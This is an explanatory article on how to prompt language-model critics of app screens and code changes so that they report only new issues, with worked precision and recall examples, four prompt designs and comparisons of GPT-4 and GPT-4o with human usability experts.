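# Prompting language-model critics to report only new issues and remember earlier findings

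## What a repeated finding is and how it is counted

A language-model critic is a model asked to find faults in a piece of work, such as the screens of an app, a change to a program, or a draft document. It returns a list of comments, and a person decides what to fix. Critics often report the same issue again on the next screen, in the next run, or after the author has already dealt with it. Designers and developers try to prevent this through the prompt, for instance by asking only for new issues or by including a record of earlier comments. Checking whether this works requires counting the repeats, which in turn requires defining a few terms.

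An *issue* is an actual fault in the work, however many times a critic reports it. A *finding* is one report by a critic. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), which compares models as code reviewers, defines a finding as a file, a range of lines, a type of problem, a severity and a description, with an optional suggested fix. A finding that matches no issue is a *false positive*. A *repeat* is a finding that describes the same thing as an earlier finding, whether or not the earlier one was true.

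Software developers read many of the comments that AI critics write. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational company in July and August 2026, and 93 percent had seen an AI review bot comment on code they were reviewing. Sixteen percent met duplicate comments at least half the time, compared with 39 percent who met too many comments and 35 percent who met inaccurate ones that often. The most common complaint, from 54 percent, was that the AI comments had not caught all the important issues. Duplicates are a fairly small nuisance by comparison, and a prompt that removed them by making the critic miss more issues would probably leave these developers worse off.

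A repeat still takes attention, because the reader has to read it to recognize it as a repeat. In the same survey, 89 percent of developers said they check whether AI comments are valid or relevant, and 28 percent found the checking difficult or slow at least half the time. Readers may also stop looking at the comments. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, cite the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to an alarm after repeated false ones, and *ConceptRM* (2026) links trivial AI review comments to "alert fatigue". There is little evidence about repeats in particular. In Yu and colleagues' data, 400 reviewers approved agent-written code more often as they saw more of it (30.5 percent of reviews in the earlier half, 36.6 percent in the later half), but seeing more agent-written code is quite different from reading the same comment twice.

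### Heuristic evaluation and the pull request

Most of the evidence comes from two settings, one in interface design and one in programming.

In a heuristic evaluation, an evaluator checks an interface against a short list of usability rules, without recruiting users. The best-known list, which Jakob Nielsen and Rolf Molich drew up in the 1990s, has ten rules, including "visibility of system status", "error prevention" and "consistency and standards". The evaluator goes through the screens, writes down each violation and rates its severity from 0 to 4. A 4 is a catastrophe that the team must fix before release, a 3 is a major problem, a 2 is a minor problem and a 1 is cosmetic. A 0 means that the rater does not think the finding is a usability problem, so a finding whose final rating is 0 is a false positive.

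In an early study that Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025) recount in *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation*, a single evaluator found only 20 to 50 percent of the problems. The usual advice is therefore to have three to five people evaluate and then merge their lists. Different evaluators normally report some of the same problems, and whoever merges the lists removes the repeats. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-4, a model now several generations old, look for problems in screenshots from a rental app and a language-learning app.

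A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program that other people inspect before the changes join the main codebase. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which a developer submits changes, reviewers comment, and the developer revises the changes for another review, until the reviewers are satisfied and someone merges them. A *re-review* is a new review of work that has changed since the last one, and a pull request may go through several.

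### Where repeats come from

**Several screens or files.** When a flaw shows in more than one place, a critic may report it in each. The rental app had a small and confusing progress bar on all five screens of its setup process. One human expert remarked on it once, on the first screen. GPT-4 commented on every one of the five that users might not know how far they were from finishing. When Zhong and colleagues merged the lists they found 8 duplicate issues from GPT-4 for the rental app and 9 for the language app, against none from the human experts, and they traced all of these to issues that recurred across screens. (Whether 8 is the number of surplus findings or of issues with a surplus is unclear. The progress bar alone accounts for four surplus findings.)

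Newer tools that review code also repeat findings. In May 2026, GitHub changed its AI reviewer, Copilot code review, to group similar comments. For example, a suggestion for a better variable name now appears once instead of at every occurrence of the name (GitHub, 2026).

**Several runs.** A model's output varies from run to run, so people run a critic several times and pool the results. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 55 percent of developers had used multiple passes or multiple agents on one pull request, or had seen others do so, and some interviewees said the passes sometimes caught the same issues. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap when AI coding agents audited 20 open-source projects for bugs. On average, 57 percent of one run's findings also appeared in another run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and 63 percent with Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.

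*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports 52 to 62 percent for pairs of sessions with the same model, but it measures a different quantity, the Jaccard index, which is the number of findings two lists share divided by the number of distinct findings in both lists combined. If each list has *n* findings and they share *s*, the index is *s*/(2*n* − *s*), so 52 to 62 percent means that each list shares roughly 69 to 76 percent of its findings with the other. The tasks also differ, so the gap between the two studies is not evidence of a difference between models.

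Different runs often describe the same issue in different words. Zhong and colleagues got "no progress indication" from one run and "lack of onboarding or progress indicator" from another, which a simple text comparison would count as two issues. Repeats across runs also carry some information, which is lost if later runs leave them out. In *PROBE*, findings that appeared in all ten GPT-5.6 Luna runs matched a known bug 10.5 percent of the time, compared with 7.0 percent for the findings of a single run.

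According to GitHub's documentation for Copilot code review as of July 2026, Copilot may repeat comments on a re-review even if the user has already resolved or downvoted them. Copilot cannot see replies to its comments. Since August, GitHub (2026) has let users submit a reason when they resolve a comment.

Whether such a repeat is a nuisance depends on what the author did after the first report. If the author tried to fix the issue and failed, the reader wants to see it again. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 34 percent of the developers who described their use of AI in review said they use it to check that earlier comments have been addressed. If the author rejected the finding, the repeat reopens a closed question, though the finding may still be true. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, sorted 470 discussions under AI review comments that developers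 had left unresolved. In 67 the developer said the suggestion was wrong, in 112 the code was intentional, and in 25 the developer accepted the point but put it off. A dismissed finding can thus be a false positive, a matter of taste or a true issue that the developer has postponed. None of the study's ten categories is for repeats, so it gives no rate for them.

All these counts depend on what makes two findings the same. Paina and colleagues ask a language model whether fixing the root cause of one would also fix the other. By that test, five complaints about one progress bar are one issue, while the same mistake made separately in twelve functions is twelve issues because each function needs its own fix. The developer might well prefer a single comment that lists all twelve places. A study that uses a looser test will find more repeats in the same output.

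### Precision, recall and the share of repeats

*Precision* is the share of findings that are true. *Recall* is the share of known issues that the critic reports at least once. The share of repeats is the number of repeats divided by the number of findings. Removing repeats alone cannot change recall, because each known issue counts only once however often the critic reports it. Removing them can raise or lower precision, depending on how the scorer counts repeats.

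Precision tends to fall as recall rises, since a critic that says less makes fewer mistakes but misses more. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) scored several AI reviewers against 1,505 ground-truth comments. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude 4.6 Opus or Qwen3.7-Max, had 23 to 29 percent recall and 7 to 8 percent precision. OpenAI's agent Codex made few comments and had 5 percent recall and 28 percent precision. Any instruction that makes a critic say less could raise its precision and lower its recall, regardless of what the instruction says about novelty.

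The word "known" in the definition of recall matters for precision too, because benchmarks compare findings with a list of issues that is never complete. Low precision can therefore result from real issues missing from the list as well as from false findings. In *PROBE*, where the list is the bugs that maintainers fixed over 18 months, no model had a precision above 8.1 percent, but a panel of AI judges confirmed 84 percent of the unmatched findings it checked as real bugs.

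### A worked example

Suppose a piece of work has 16 issues and a critic makes 20 findings. Eight are distinct and true, and six are distinct and false. The remaining six are repeats, four of true findings and two of false ones. Recall is 8/16 (50 percent), and the share of repeats is 6/20 (30 percent). Precision is 12/20 (60 percent) counting repeats and 8/14 (57 percent) without them.

Published studies disagree on which of these to use, and some use neither. *PROBE* defines precision as the proportion of findings that match a known bug, which would count all twelve true findings here. Song credits each planted error once per review and treats unmatched findings as false positives. If repeated reports of an error count as unmatched, the same critic scores 8/20, or 40 percent. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a benchmark that pairs AI comments one-to-one with human ones, would class the four surplus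 true findings as "plausible", separate from fabricated comments.

The table shows the critic's original output and three possible results of changing the prompt to stop the repetition.

| What the new prompt removes | Findings left | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (precision includes repeats) | 20 | 12/20 (60%) | 8/16 (50%) |
| The 6 repeats | 14 | 8/14 (57%) | 8/16 (50%) |
| The 6 repeats and 3 false positives | 11 | 8/11 (73%) | 8/16 (50%) |
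| The 6 repeats and 2 true findings | 12 | 6/12 (50%) | 6/16 (38%) |

Removing only the repeats gives the reader six fewer comments to read without losing any findings. The six distinct false claims remain, and someone still has to refute each one. Precision falls slightly, because more of the repeats were of true findings than of false ones. Under the strict 8/20 rule, precision would instead appear to rise from 40 to 57 percent, even though the same false claims remain.

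The last row is worrying because the critic has dropped two real issues, yet its precision under the strict rule rises from 40 to 50 percent. The list is also shorter than in the harmless case, which a busy reader may mistake for success. The loss shows up only in recall, which can't be measured without knowing what the issues were.

Zhong and colleagues found far fewer duplicates than severity-0 issues in GPT-4's output. They removed 8 duplicates for the rental app and 9 for the language app, then rated 43 and 52 of the remaining issues at severity 0. A prompt that only stopped repeats would have left the designers with most of the useless reading.

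When someone reports that a prompt made a critic's output shorter or more precise, we should ask whether the prompt removed only repeats or also removed false positives or true issues.

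## How the prompts work and how they could fail

A prompt can stop a critic from repeating itself in four basic ways. It can ask for new issues only, include a list of earlier findings, show several screens at once, or give examples of findings that people have rejected. A small invented example shows how these differ.

An app has a five-screen sign-up flow: email, password, home address, notifications and a summary. Every screen has a thin progress bar at the top with no numbers or labels, so users can't tell how many steps remain. The main button reads "Next" on screens 1 to 3 and "Create account" on screen 5. On screen 4 it reads "Finish", even though another screen follows.

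The flow therefore has two issues. The wrong button label is a *cross-screen issue*, one that a reviewer can notice only by comparing screens. "Finish" would be a fine label for a last screen, and nothing on screen 4 shows that it isn't the last.

Our critic also wrongly complains on every screen that the phone's Wi-Fi icon is not standard. (GPT-4 made this complaint in the study by Zhong and colleagues, treating part of the phone's own software as part of the app.) If the critic reviews each screen in a separate call (one prompt and one response), it misses the button and returns five findings about the progress bar and five about the Wi-Fi icon, so eight of the ten are repeats.

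### A novelty instruction alone

A *novelty instruction* is a sentence telling the critic to report only issues not yet reported:

> Here is one screen of a sign-up flow. List its usability issues. Report only issues that have not been reported before.

Zhong and colleagues suggested something like this after they found GPT-4's duplicates, but they did not test it.

A language model can use material from an earlier call only if the software around it puts that material back into the prompt. If the software sends the five screens in separate calls without the earlier findings, the prompt for screen 3 is the same whether or not the call for screen 1 produced a finding about the progress bar. The critic then can't distinguish new issues from ones it has already reported.

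The instruction may still change the output, because the critic could treat obvious issues as already reported and omit them, which would be worse than repeating them. Suppose the critic reports the bar with the same probability *p* on each screen. The average number of reports is 5*p*, and the chance that no call reports the bar is (1 − *p*)⁵. With *p* at 0.9, the reader gets 4.5 reports on average and will almost certainly hear about the bar. To bring the average down to one report, the instruction would have to lower *p* to 0.2, and the critic would then miss the bar 33 percent of the time. It would report the bar exactly once only 41 percent of the time, which is the highest chance any value of *p* gives.

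Including the screen's number in the prompt can help a little with this, since the critic could follow a rule such as "report faults in the header only on screen 1". But with that rule, the critic would miss a header fault that first appears on screen 3, and it could still repeat findings across several runs on the same screen.

If all five screens go through one conversation, the software normally sends the earlier messages back to the model each time, so the instruction has something to refer to. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of keeping earlier answers in view on questions with many acceptable answers, such as naming a capital city in Africa. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro each answered 100 questions eight times. A standing instruction to give novel answers made the answers only slightly more varied when the models couldn't see their earlier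 ones. When the earlier answers stayed in the conversation and the researchers asked for a different one, all three models roughly matched the variety of eight human writers.

These models are now old, and the questions were much easier than a design review. A model asked for another African capital has many to choose from, whereas screen 3 of the sign-up flow has only one issue for a critic to find. A critic that has already reported that issue should report nothing.

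### A running issue list

A *running issue list* records earlier findings, often with their status, and is updated after each pass. It works across separate calls because the software includes the list in the critic's prompt each time.

> Here is screen 2 of 5, followed by a list of earlier findings. If a listed issue also appears here, write only its number. Report an issue as new if it would need a different fix. If there is nothing new, write "none".

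After screen 1, the list might look like this:

| No. | Place | Description | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Header, screen 1 | Users cannot tell how many steps remain | Thin bar with no numbers or labels | Open |
| 2 | Status bar, screen 1 | Wi-Fi icon is not standard | Icon at top right | Open |

The place helps a designer find the fault but is poor for recognizing a repeat, because the same bar is in a different place on screen 2 and two unrelated faults can share one header. The description is better for recognizing repeats, though its wording will vary. The evidence lets a person or a later call check whether the entry is true and whether the fault is still there. The status determines what the critic should do if the fault turns up again.

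New findings then have to be matched to old entries. In this prompt, the critic does this during the review by checking whether one fix would deal with both. A separate call could also compare the two lists afterwards.

The simplest way to update the list is to have the critic rewrite it after each screen, but any mistake then goes into every later prompt. It seems safer for an ordinary program to add entries and screen numbers, and for people to set the status. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes such an arrangement in Kleene, a code reviewer at GA technologies. Kleene merges duplicate comments into one for the developer to read but keeps a separate record of each original. It saves the developer's decisions at the end of the session, and a comment without a decision stays pending and may later expire. The status rules in Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code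 Review at scale* (2026) have the critic repeat an unfixed finding but drop one that a developer has answered with "won't fix".

On the sign-up flow, the critic writes "1, 2" for screen 2, and the program adds that screen to both entries. By screen 5 the reader has one finding about the progress bar, covering all five screens, and one about the Wi-Fi icon.

The critic still misses the "Finish" button. The list records only faults, and the "Next" buttons on screens 1 to 3 were not faults, so the call for screen 4 has nothing to compare "Finish" with. By the time the critic reaches screen 5, which shows that screen 4 was not the last, "Finish" is no longer in its prompt. A longer record that included every button label would solve this particular problem, but someone would have to guess which harmless details will matter later.

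### Several screens in one call

*Multi-screen context* means giving the critic several screens of one interface together, in order, so that it can compare them.

> Here are the five screens of a sign-up flow, in order. Compare them. Report each issue once and name every screen where it appears. Also report any labels or steps that do not fit together.

Now the critic can find the "Finish" button, and it can report the progress bar once with five screen numbers.

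The request to report each issue once is probably necessary, because GPT-4 gave Zhong and colleagues duplicates even when they showed it all the screenshots for a task together. The request to compare seems to matter too. GPT-4 reported cross-screen findings only after they told it that the screenshots were in order and asked it to consider the interaction across them. They noticed this while refining the prompt and did not run a controlled comparison.

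The alternative, sending one screen per call with a list of earlier findings, needs a much shorter prompt. Length limits used to force this choice. The design plugin in Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), *Generating Automatic Feedback on UI Mockups with Large Language Models*, reviewed one screen at a time because more would not fit. Current models accept far longer prompts, but how well they use them depends on the task. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) had five models look up facts in an invented encyclopedia, and all were almost perfect up to about 64,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). *General Decision Models* (2026) found that, on different tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 lost accuracy beyond 16,000 tokens and made least use of evidence in the middle of the prompt.

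To notice that screen 4 contradicts screen 5, a critic must connect two facts without knowing in advance which two, so I expect the lookup results to overstate how well critics do this. Both studies used text, and results may differ for screenshots.

Shortening the record can hurt performance too. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) gave models tasks with up to 32 dependent steps. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36 percent when the models kept their full history, and by about 50 percent when they worked from a compressed one. Putting all the steps into a single prompt also lowered performance from the start, so the results don't clearly favor one big call. They do suggest that a carried list loses information a reviewer would have wanted. For a large app, a sensible compromise is to group the screens that users pass through together, show each group in one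 call, and carry a list from one group to the next.

### Dismissed findings as examples

The last design shows the critic what people have already rejected:

> The team rejected the finding below. Do not report it, or anything else that is wrong for the same reason.
>
> "The Wi-Fi icon is not standard." Reason: the phone draws this icon and the app cannot change it.

A dismissed example is supposed to cover a whole class of issues, while an entry in a running issue list covers only one, so here the critic should also stop flagging the battery and the clock. Of the four designs, only this one is meant to prevent false positives that the critic has not made yet. It leaves all five findings about the progress bar, since nobody rejected those. Duan and colleagues built a version of this into their plugin. When a designer hides a suggestion, the plugin passes it back to GPT-4.

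If the team dismisses the progress bar finding because a redesign is due next month, and the example omits that reason, the critic will learn from the example that unclear progress bars are acceptable. It may then ignore one in the checkout flow, which nobody plans to redesign. Cynthia and colleagues found that developers do postpone fixing real issues in this way.

If the critic follows each prompt perfectly, the sign-up flow gives these results:

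| Prompt | Progress bar findings | "Finish" button | Wi-Fi findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction, separate calls | 5 | Missed | 5 |
| Novelty instruction, separate calls | 5 | Missed | 5 |
| Novelty instruction, one conversation | 1 | Can be found at screen 5 | 1 |
| Running issue list, separate calls | 1 | Missed | 1 |
| All screens in one call | 1 | Found | 1 |
| Dismissed example, separate calls | 5 | Missed | 0 |

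If one call included all the screens and the dismissed Wi-Fi complaint, the critic would report only the two real issues. But actual critics don't follow prompts perfectly, and they could also fail by following them too literally.

### Old issues in new words

Entry 1 in the prompt's list of earlier findings is that users cannot tell how many steps remain. On screen 3, the critic might write that "the header gives no sense of how long sign-up will take" and count it as new. Models reword the same issue from run to run. We are inferring that they also do this when the list is in the prompt, and the closest measurements concern forbidden words.

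In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two small open models play Taboo in Italian. A Taboo player describes a word without using certain related words, and the prompt also banned other words from the same roots. Google's Gemma 3 4B obeyed fully on 91.2 percent of the 194 cards, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on 97.4 percent. Without the ban, valid descriptions were much rarer (34.0 percent for Gemma). With its reasoning turned off, gpt-oss-20b's score fell to 72.2 percent. With reasoning on, its only violations were related forms of forbidden words.

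A critic with an issue list may well fail in the same way, by reporting a listed issue again in different words. There are many more ways to restate an idea than to vary a word, so I expect a higher failure rate.

The failures may be concentrated on the most obvious issues, such as a progress bar that is unclear on every screen, because a critic is already inclined to mention them. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked Qwen2.5-7B questions with one natural answer and told it not to use that word. The model used the word anyway in 5 percent of samples when its probability of saying it without the instruction was below 20 percent, and in 44 percent when that probability was 80 percent or more. Sometimes naming the word made it more likely to appear. Rana tested only one small model, and the test was harsh, but *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found a milder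 version of the pattern when models write programs. They almost always followed constraints that matched how they usually write code, and followed constraints that conflicted with it about 9 percentage points less often.

The same study suggests that models follow "use X" more easily than "do not use Y". This is why the running-list prompt asks the critic to write an old issue's entry number instead of just keeping quiet about it. However, prohibitions may still be fairly reliable. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an experiment by Mittal in which models had to follow formatting rules while working on a second task. Compliance dropped sharply for rules about the end of the answer but hardly at all for prohibitions.

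A critic can also repeat an old issue while saying that it is skipping it. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) includes a test in which models must write without a certain letter. Claude 4.7 Opus failed 146 times, and in 46 of those it used the letter by restating the rule. A critic would make a similar mistake by writing "As already noted, the progress bar is unclear", which the reader still has to read. Software can hide a bare entry number much more easily than a sentence like that.

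### A list that grows too long

Eliav also asked the five models to write a short essay that followed between 10 and 160 rules, most of which named words to use or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 94 percent of essays with 10 rules, 24 percent with 40, and none with 80. The other models' rates were also at or near zero with 80 rules.

A list of 80 findings can still prevent most repeats even if the critic rarely follows every entry. A model that follows each rule 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, will follow all 80 in under 2 percent of essays. But a critic that mishandled one entry in twenty would produce at most about four repeats from that list. The share of individual instructions that a model follows is therefore a better guide. Kutomanov cites a 2025 test of 20 models in which the best one followed 68 percent of 500 instructions. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*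 (2026) found that compliance dropped for nearly all models beyond 15 constraints. None of these numbers gives a safe length for an issue list, because an entry is not quite a rule and matters only where the fault is visible.

The position of an entry also matters. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, most models obeyed the early items in a list best, while Claude and Gemini did better with later ones. Gathering scattered instructions in one place seems more dependable than relying on position within a list. Kutomanov describes a 2024 experiment in which repeating all the requirements from a long conversation at its end raised compliance by 22 points. A list should work better as one block near the end of the prompt than as remarks scattered through the chat.

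Contradictory entries may do more harm than long ones. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text did not hurt one model's performance, but a single statement giving a rival answer to the question multiplied the models' losses by 9 to 110. Kutomanov reports a related result by Wang and Sun, who asked models for the latest value after a stream of updates and found that accuracy fell steadily as outdated values accumulated.

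An issue log that lists entry 1 as open, then fixed, then open again is this kind of text. I don't know whether the largest current models would have trouble with it, but it takes no extra effort to have the program overwrite the old status instead of adding a line.

Many tools summarize a conversation when it grows too long, and the summary may omit the list or the instruction to use it. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) is about systems that drop a user's side conditions in this step. Keeping the list in a file and inserting it into each prompt avoids the problem. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* describes a similar precaution: Kleene's reviewers write each comment to a file as soon as they find it.

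### Real issues that disappear

If tapping "Edit" on the summary screen also resets the progress bar to zero, that is a separate fault with its own fix. But the critic may match it to entry 1 because both concern the same bar. The reader then gets "1" for screen 5 and has no reason to look further. I know of no measurement of how often this happens with a list.

Anyone who merges findings faces the same difficulty. *Recommending Usability Improvements with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that reports one issue under several usability rules and then groups the duplicates. The paper notes a trade-off between removing redundancy and keeping "partly distinct issues" apart. It assumes that the merged description would still include the main points of a wrongly grouped issue. A critic that writes only an entry number would lose those points, so it may be worth the extra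 words to have it note anything that differs from the entry.

A false entry can also survive without anyone checking it again. If nobody dismisses the Wi-Fi complaint, each later call matches it and adds another screen, and by the end it appears to have support from five reviews. Agreement between *independent passes*, in which the critic doesn't see earlier findings, is some evidence that a finding is correct, because each pass would have to make the same mistake separately. In an *informed pass*, the prompt includes earlier findings, so agreement is little evidence because the critic may be copying them.

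This too is only reasoning. Some indirect evidence suggests that current models could catch such errors if asked. When Eliav put false statements about the encyclopedia to the five models, they agreed at most 8.3 percent of the time in any condition, though with very long texts they often declined to answer. The running-list prompt, however, has no instruction to check whether the entries are true.

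A fixed issue can also return. Suppose the designers add step numbers to the progress bar and mark entry 1 as fixed, but a month later a new version of the header drops the numbers. A critic that follows an instruction to skip everything on the list won't report the missing numbers. The prompt therefore has to include an instruction to report any issue marked as fixed if it reappears.

The list may also steer attention. A critic that reads twelve entries about wording might look for a thirteenth and overlook the layout, or it might treat wording as fully covered and stop reading the labels. Whether either happens, and which is more likely, is a guess. The nearest evidence comes from *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), which reports that critics given questions and answers about a document sometimes criticized the answers instead.

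### Invented issues

Screens 2 and 3 of the sign-up flow contain nothing new after screen 1, so a critic that always reports an issue will have to make one up for each of them.

A quota makes this worse. The prompt that Zhong and colleagues used asked for at least two problems for each of ten usability rules, which is 20 findings. On the sign-up flow, at least 18 of those would have to be repeats or false positives. (Their two real apps had more than a hundred issues each, so the quota was less absurd there.)

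How strongly a prompt pushes for faults can greatly affect a model's judgments. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), models given an aggressive reviewing prompt rejected an average of 63.8 percent of sound research proposals. The rate was almost as high, at 61.3 percent, for proposals from papers that conferences had selected for a talk or a spotlight, which makes it less likely that the models were noticing real flaws that human reviewers had missed.

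Asking for a fuller report does much less damage, at least with current models. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reported that GPT-4o rejected 184 correct programs on one benchmark when it gave only a verdict, and 451 when it also had to explain the verdict. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six newer models and corrected the benchmark's labels. Asking for an explanation and a fix then raised the share of correct programs the models rejected from 3.7 to 5.9 percent. When they rightly rejected a faulty program, 93 percent of their fixes passed the tests. So the evidence field in a running issue list is probably worth the extra wrong rejections.

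None of these experiments included a request for *new* issues. Song comes closer. Its second rounds of review added several false positives for every true finding, which Song attributes to the pressure to find something new. But the second reviewers who had seen nothing of the first round added the most false positives, so a request for novelty can't be the whole cause. The obvious remedy is to give the critic explicit permission to report nothing, so the running-list prompt ends with that.

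## Comparisons with human usability experts

Comparing a critic's findings with those of human experts usually requires merging the lists, which reveals the critic's repeats. Two studies from 2025 reported the number of repeats, one after giving the model all the screens of a task together and the other after giving it one screen at a time. Both used GPT-4-era models and neither tested a prompt to prevent repetition, so their results describe how older critics behaved without such a prompt.

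### All the screens of a task together

Zhong and colleagues took screenshots of someone doing four tasks in each of their two apps, such as setting up a search or booking an apartment tour. They then settled on a prompt after several revisions.

The researchers' first prompt briefly described the task and asked for two problems for each of Nielsen's ten rules. GPT-4 often answered with praise, such as saying that the icons at the bottom of the screen were intuitive. When the researchers also asked for a rationale, a severity rating and a precise description of each problem, GPT-4 began to report real faults, but none that involved more than one screen. They then added that the screenshots "are given in the order that they show up in the application" and that GPT-4 should "consider the interaction across the screens". With this prompt, GPT-4 reported that the progress indicator was inconsistent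 and that a button might not be where it was on the previous screen. These longer answers reached the model's output limit, so in the final version GPT-4 applied five of the rules and then went through the same screenshots again with the other five.

The added sentence probably helped, but the trials were not a controlled comparison. The earlier prompt mentions one screenshot and the later one mentions several, so GPT-4 may also have received more screens.

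The researchers hired ten freelance practitioners, five for each app, who worked from the same screenshots with similar instructions. Five trained research assistants also reviewed the apps. The researchers merged everyone's findings, including GPT-4's, into one list per app and removed repeats and non-issues. This left 133 issues in the rental app and 113 in the language app. GPT-4 had found 73 and 77 percent of them, respectively. The five experts for each app had together found 57 and 63 percent, and a single expert had found 18 and 17 percent on average.

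These recall figures are somewhat biased toward GPT-4 because the list of issues includes its own findings. Any issue that only GPT-4 found lowers the experts' recall, and issues that everyone missed are not counted.

GPT-4 reported 43 and 52 non-issues, while the experts reported only 6 and 3. With repeats removed, GPT-4's precision works out to 69 percent (97 of 140 findings) and 63 percent (87 of 139). The experts' precision was 93 and 96 percent. Of the 43 non-issues in the rental app, 18 came from misreading part of the screen, such as taking a banner for a button. Another 18 came from missing knowledge of a convention. For example, GPT-4 reported that the button for switching between the map and the list attracted too much attention, though rental apps commonly make it stand out.

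Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse than GPT-4 with the same prompt. They found 57 to 59 percent of the issues in each app and reported more non-issues across the two apps (137 and 123, compared with 95 for GPT-4). Zhong and colleagues do not say how often these two models repeated themselves.

### How much GPT-4 repeated itself

As with the progress bar, GPT-4 reported an excess of search filters on every screen where the problem appeared, but an expert mentioned it only on the first screen.

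The researchers counted 8 duplicates in one app and 9 in the other. If each duplicate is one extra report of an issue already found, duplicates made up only 5 or 6 percent of GPT-4's output. But each might instead be an issue that GPT-4 reported several times. If each of those issues appeared on five screens, as the progress bar issue did, repeats would make up 19 percent of the output for the rental app and 21 percent for the language app.

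The experts' count of zero duplicates presumably means that no expert repeated an issue within their own list. Different experts' lists must have overlapped a good deal, since in the rental app the five experts found 24 issues each on average but only 76 between them. Yet the study quotes two experts who came close to repeating themselves. One who had criticized the inconsistent colors wrote "more inconsistency in the use of colors" in a later task, and another shortened a remark about a confusing header to "Pagination unclear" the second time. The researchers may have counted these as new issues because they concerned different screens. A stricter count would have included some repeats by the experts, though shorter ones than GPT-4's.

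Zhong and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was treating each screen as a separate piece of work, so they proposed instructing it to report only new issues. The instruction would have had earlier findings to refer to, because GPT-4 had all of the screens for a task in its prompt and could draw on its own earlier sentences as it wrote. They also suggested a retrieval system that would look up earlier material and put it back into the prompt, but they tested neither idea.

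### Cross-screen issues

GPT-4 was weaker at comparing screens. It found 3 of the 7 cross-screen issues in the rental app and 3 of the 6 in the language app, while the experts found 6 and 5. One expert noticed that the language app used "courses", "collections", "lessons" and "sessions" inconsistently across screens. Another noticed that one screen in a setup process had a full-screen layout and a blurred background, unlike the rest.

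GPT-4 missed seven cross-screen issues, all of which broke the rule on consistency and standards. It missed 13 issues under that rule in total, so better comparison between screens could have considerably improved its performance in one of its weakest areas.

However, this compared one model with five people. A single expert found less than a third as many issues overall as the five did together, so one expert working alone might have done no better than GPT-4 on cross-screen issues. The study does not give individual results for these issues, and there were only 13 of them in the two apps.

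GPT-4 found fewer than half of the issues that required comparing screens, even though it had the screens, their order and an instruction to consider them together.

### One screen at a time

In *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?*, Guerino, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) reviewed a Brazilian public website that shows maps and charts about mineral production. They chose 20 screenshots that covered most of its functions and ran the same prompt once on each with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The prompt listed Nielsen's rules, told the model to act as a designer and think step by step, and asked for a table with one row per problem.

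GPT-4o produced 111 findings, or between five and six per screenshot. Two researchers merged findings that described the same problem on different screenshots, which removed 43 (38.7 percent). They rejected 27 of the remaining 68 as false positives, leaving 41.

The paper reports a false-positive rate of 24.3 percent, or 27 of 111 findings. But the researchers merged the 43 repeats before judging the findings, so some repeats may also have been false. Of the 68 distinct findings, 27 (39.7 percent) were false, so precision without repeats was 60.3 percent.

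Someone reading GPT-4o's raw output would have met false findings at a rate somewhere between these extremes:

| If the 43 repeats were | False findings among all 111 |
|---|---|
| All repeats of real issues | 27 (24.3%) |
| All repeats of false positives | 70 (63.1%) |

The rate was at least 24.3 percent. It would have been about 40 percent if GPT-4o repeated true and false findings equally often.

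The researchers disagreed with 15 of the 27 false positives, and 3 were too vague to check. In the other 9, GPT-4o reported problems that a still image cannot confirm, such as a sidebar item giving no feedback when clicked. When the researchers tried the working site, the item did give feedback. A second screenshot taken just after the click might have prevented some of these mistakes. The study did not test this possible benefit of multi-screen context, which is separate from reducing repeats.

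Three experts had evaluated the same site together for an earlier study and listed 66 issues. GPT-4o found 14 of them (21.2 percent), plus 27 issues that were not on their list. This measure is harsher than the one Zhong and colleagues used, because it doesn't count issues the experts missed. Judging by Zhong and colleagues' figures, GPT-4 found at least 40 of the 76 issues that their experts had found in the rental app, or 53 percent. The gap between the two studies is therefore large, but smaller than comparing 73 percent with 21 percent suggests.

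The count of 43 repeats also depends on judgment, and others could reasonably have counted more or fewer. The researchers were sometimes generous in matching GPT-4o's findings to the experts'. They paired its complaint about inconsistent search fields with an expert's question about why the site had a country filter when it covered only Brazil. But the 41 issues they kept include three with nearly identical titles about the visibility of the system's status.

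The study has no count of cross-screen issues, and GPT-4o never had two screens in one prompt to compare.

### Whether shared screens explain the difference

Repeats made up 39 percent of the findings when each screen had its own call, and perhaps 5 or 6 percent when GPT-4 received a task's screens together. The shared context may well have reduced repeats, but the studies also used different models and prompts, and they counted repeats differently. The material differed too. A map website is likely to show the same menu and zoom buttons on most of its pages, which gives a critic more chances to repeat a complaint than a sequence of app screens does. Confirming the effect of shared context would require a test with the same model on the same screens.

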